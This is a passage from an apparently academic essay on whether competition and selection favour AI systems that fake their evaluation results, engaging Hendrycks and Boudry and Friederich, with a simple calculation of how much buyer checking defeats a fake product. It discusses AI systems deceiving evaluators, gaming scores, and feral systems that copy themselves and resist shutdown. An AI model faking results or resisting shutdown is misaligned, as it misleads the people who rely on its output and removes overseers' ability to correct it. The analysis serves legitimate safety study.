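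A wireheader that pleases its evaluators is much more likely to survive. Hendrycks's argument implies that competition will favour it whenever customers or managers cannot tell its results from real ones, or cannot wait for them to be checked. A developer who wants honest systems may then lose to a less careful competitor.

Boudry and Friederich's account is less reassuring here than it is about selfishness, because breeders can select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can act only on "external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. A dog's owner sees its temperament every day, but a developer who wants honest AI systems selects the ones that appear honest, and some of those may be deceptive.

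They do consider that an AI system might hide its motives from its selectors. They reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness first evolved. That is a reasonable answer to an argument about selfishness, but a system can fake a score without wishing to survive. The organisms that stopped replicating in Ofria's test environment had no motives, and nothing in Zhang and colleagues' account suggests that agent 114 was trying to preserve itself.

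Boudry and Friederich add that deception would have to build up over many generations without developers responding to it. Deception builds up this way in Harris's model, but the people in the model never change how they evaluate programs. How far deception can go in practice therefore depends on how often developers discover it and whether they then improve their checks.

A rough calculation shows how much checking a market might need. Suppose an honest product is worth 0.8 to every buyer, while a fake seems to be worth 1.0 but is really worth 0.5. If a fraction k of buyers find out the true value, the fake's average apparent value is

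0.5k + 1.0(1 − k) = 1 − 0.5k.

If sales follow apparent value, the fake outsells the honest product unless more than 40% of buyers find out it is fake. One buyer who finds out can tell many others, so far fewer buyers may need to check for themselves in a market with good public reviews or independent testing.

Companies also copy one another's methods, which Boudry and Friederich call horizontal transmission. In Harris's tree, a fake can spread only from a program to its descendants. In a real industry, several companies might adopt the same faulty test or training method, and their unrelated systems could then start faking in the same way. Companies can also copy a remedy, so the problem can be fixed without the line that has started to wirehead dying out.

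Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's conclusion would hold if AI systems "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Selection would then favour systems that preserve themselves and resist shutdown. Feral systems might still fake results to get money or computing power from people, but they would gain nothing from a high score that nobody else acts on. An idle wireheader would lose its computing power to systems that work to acquire more, unless it first made itself secure, as the agent does in Cohen and colleagues' argument.
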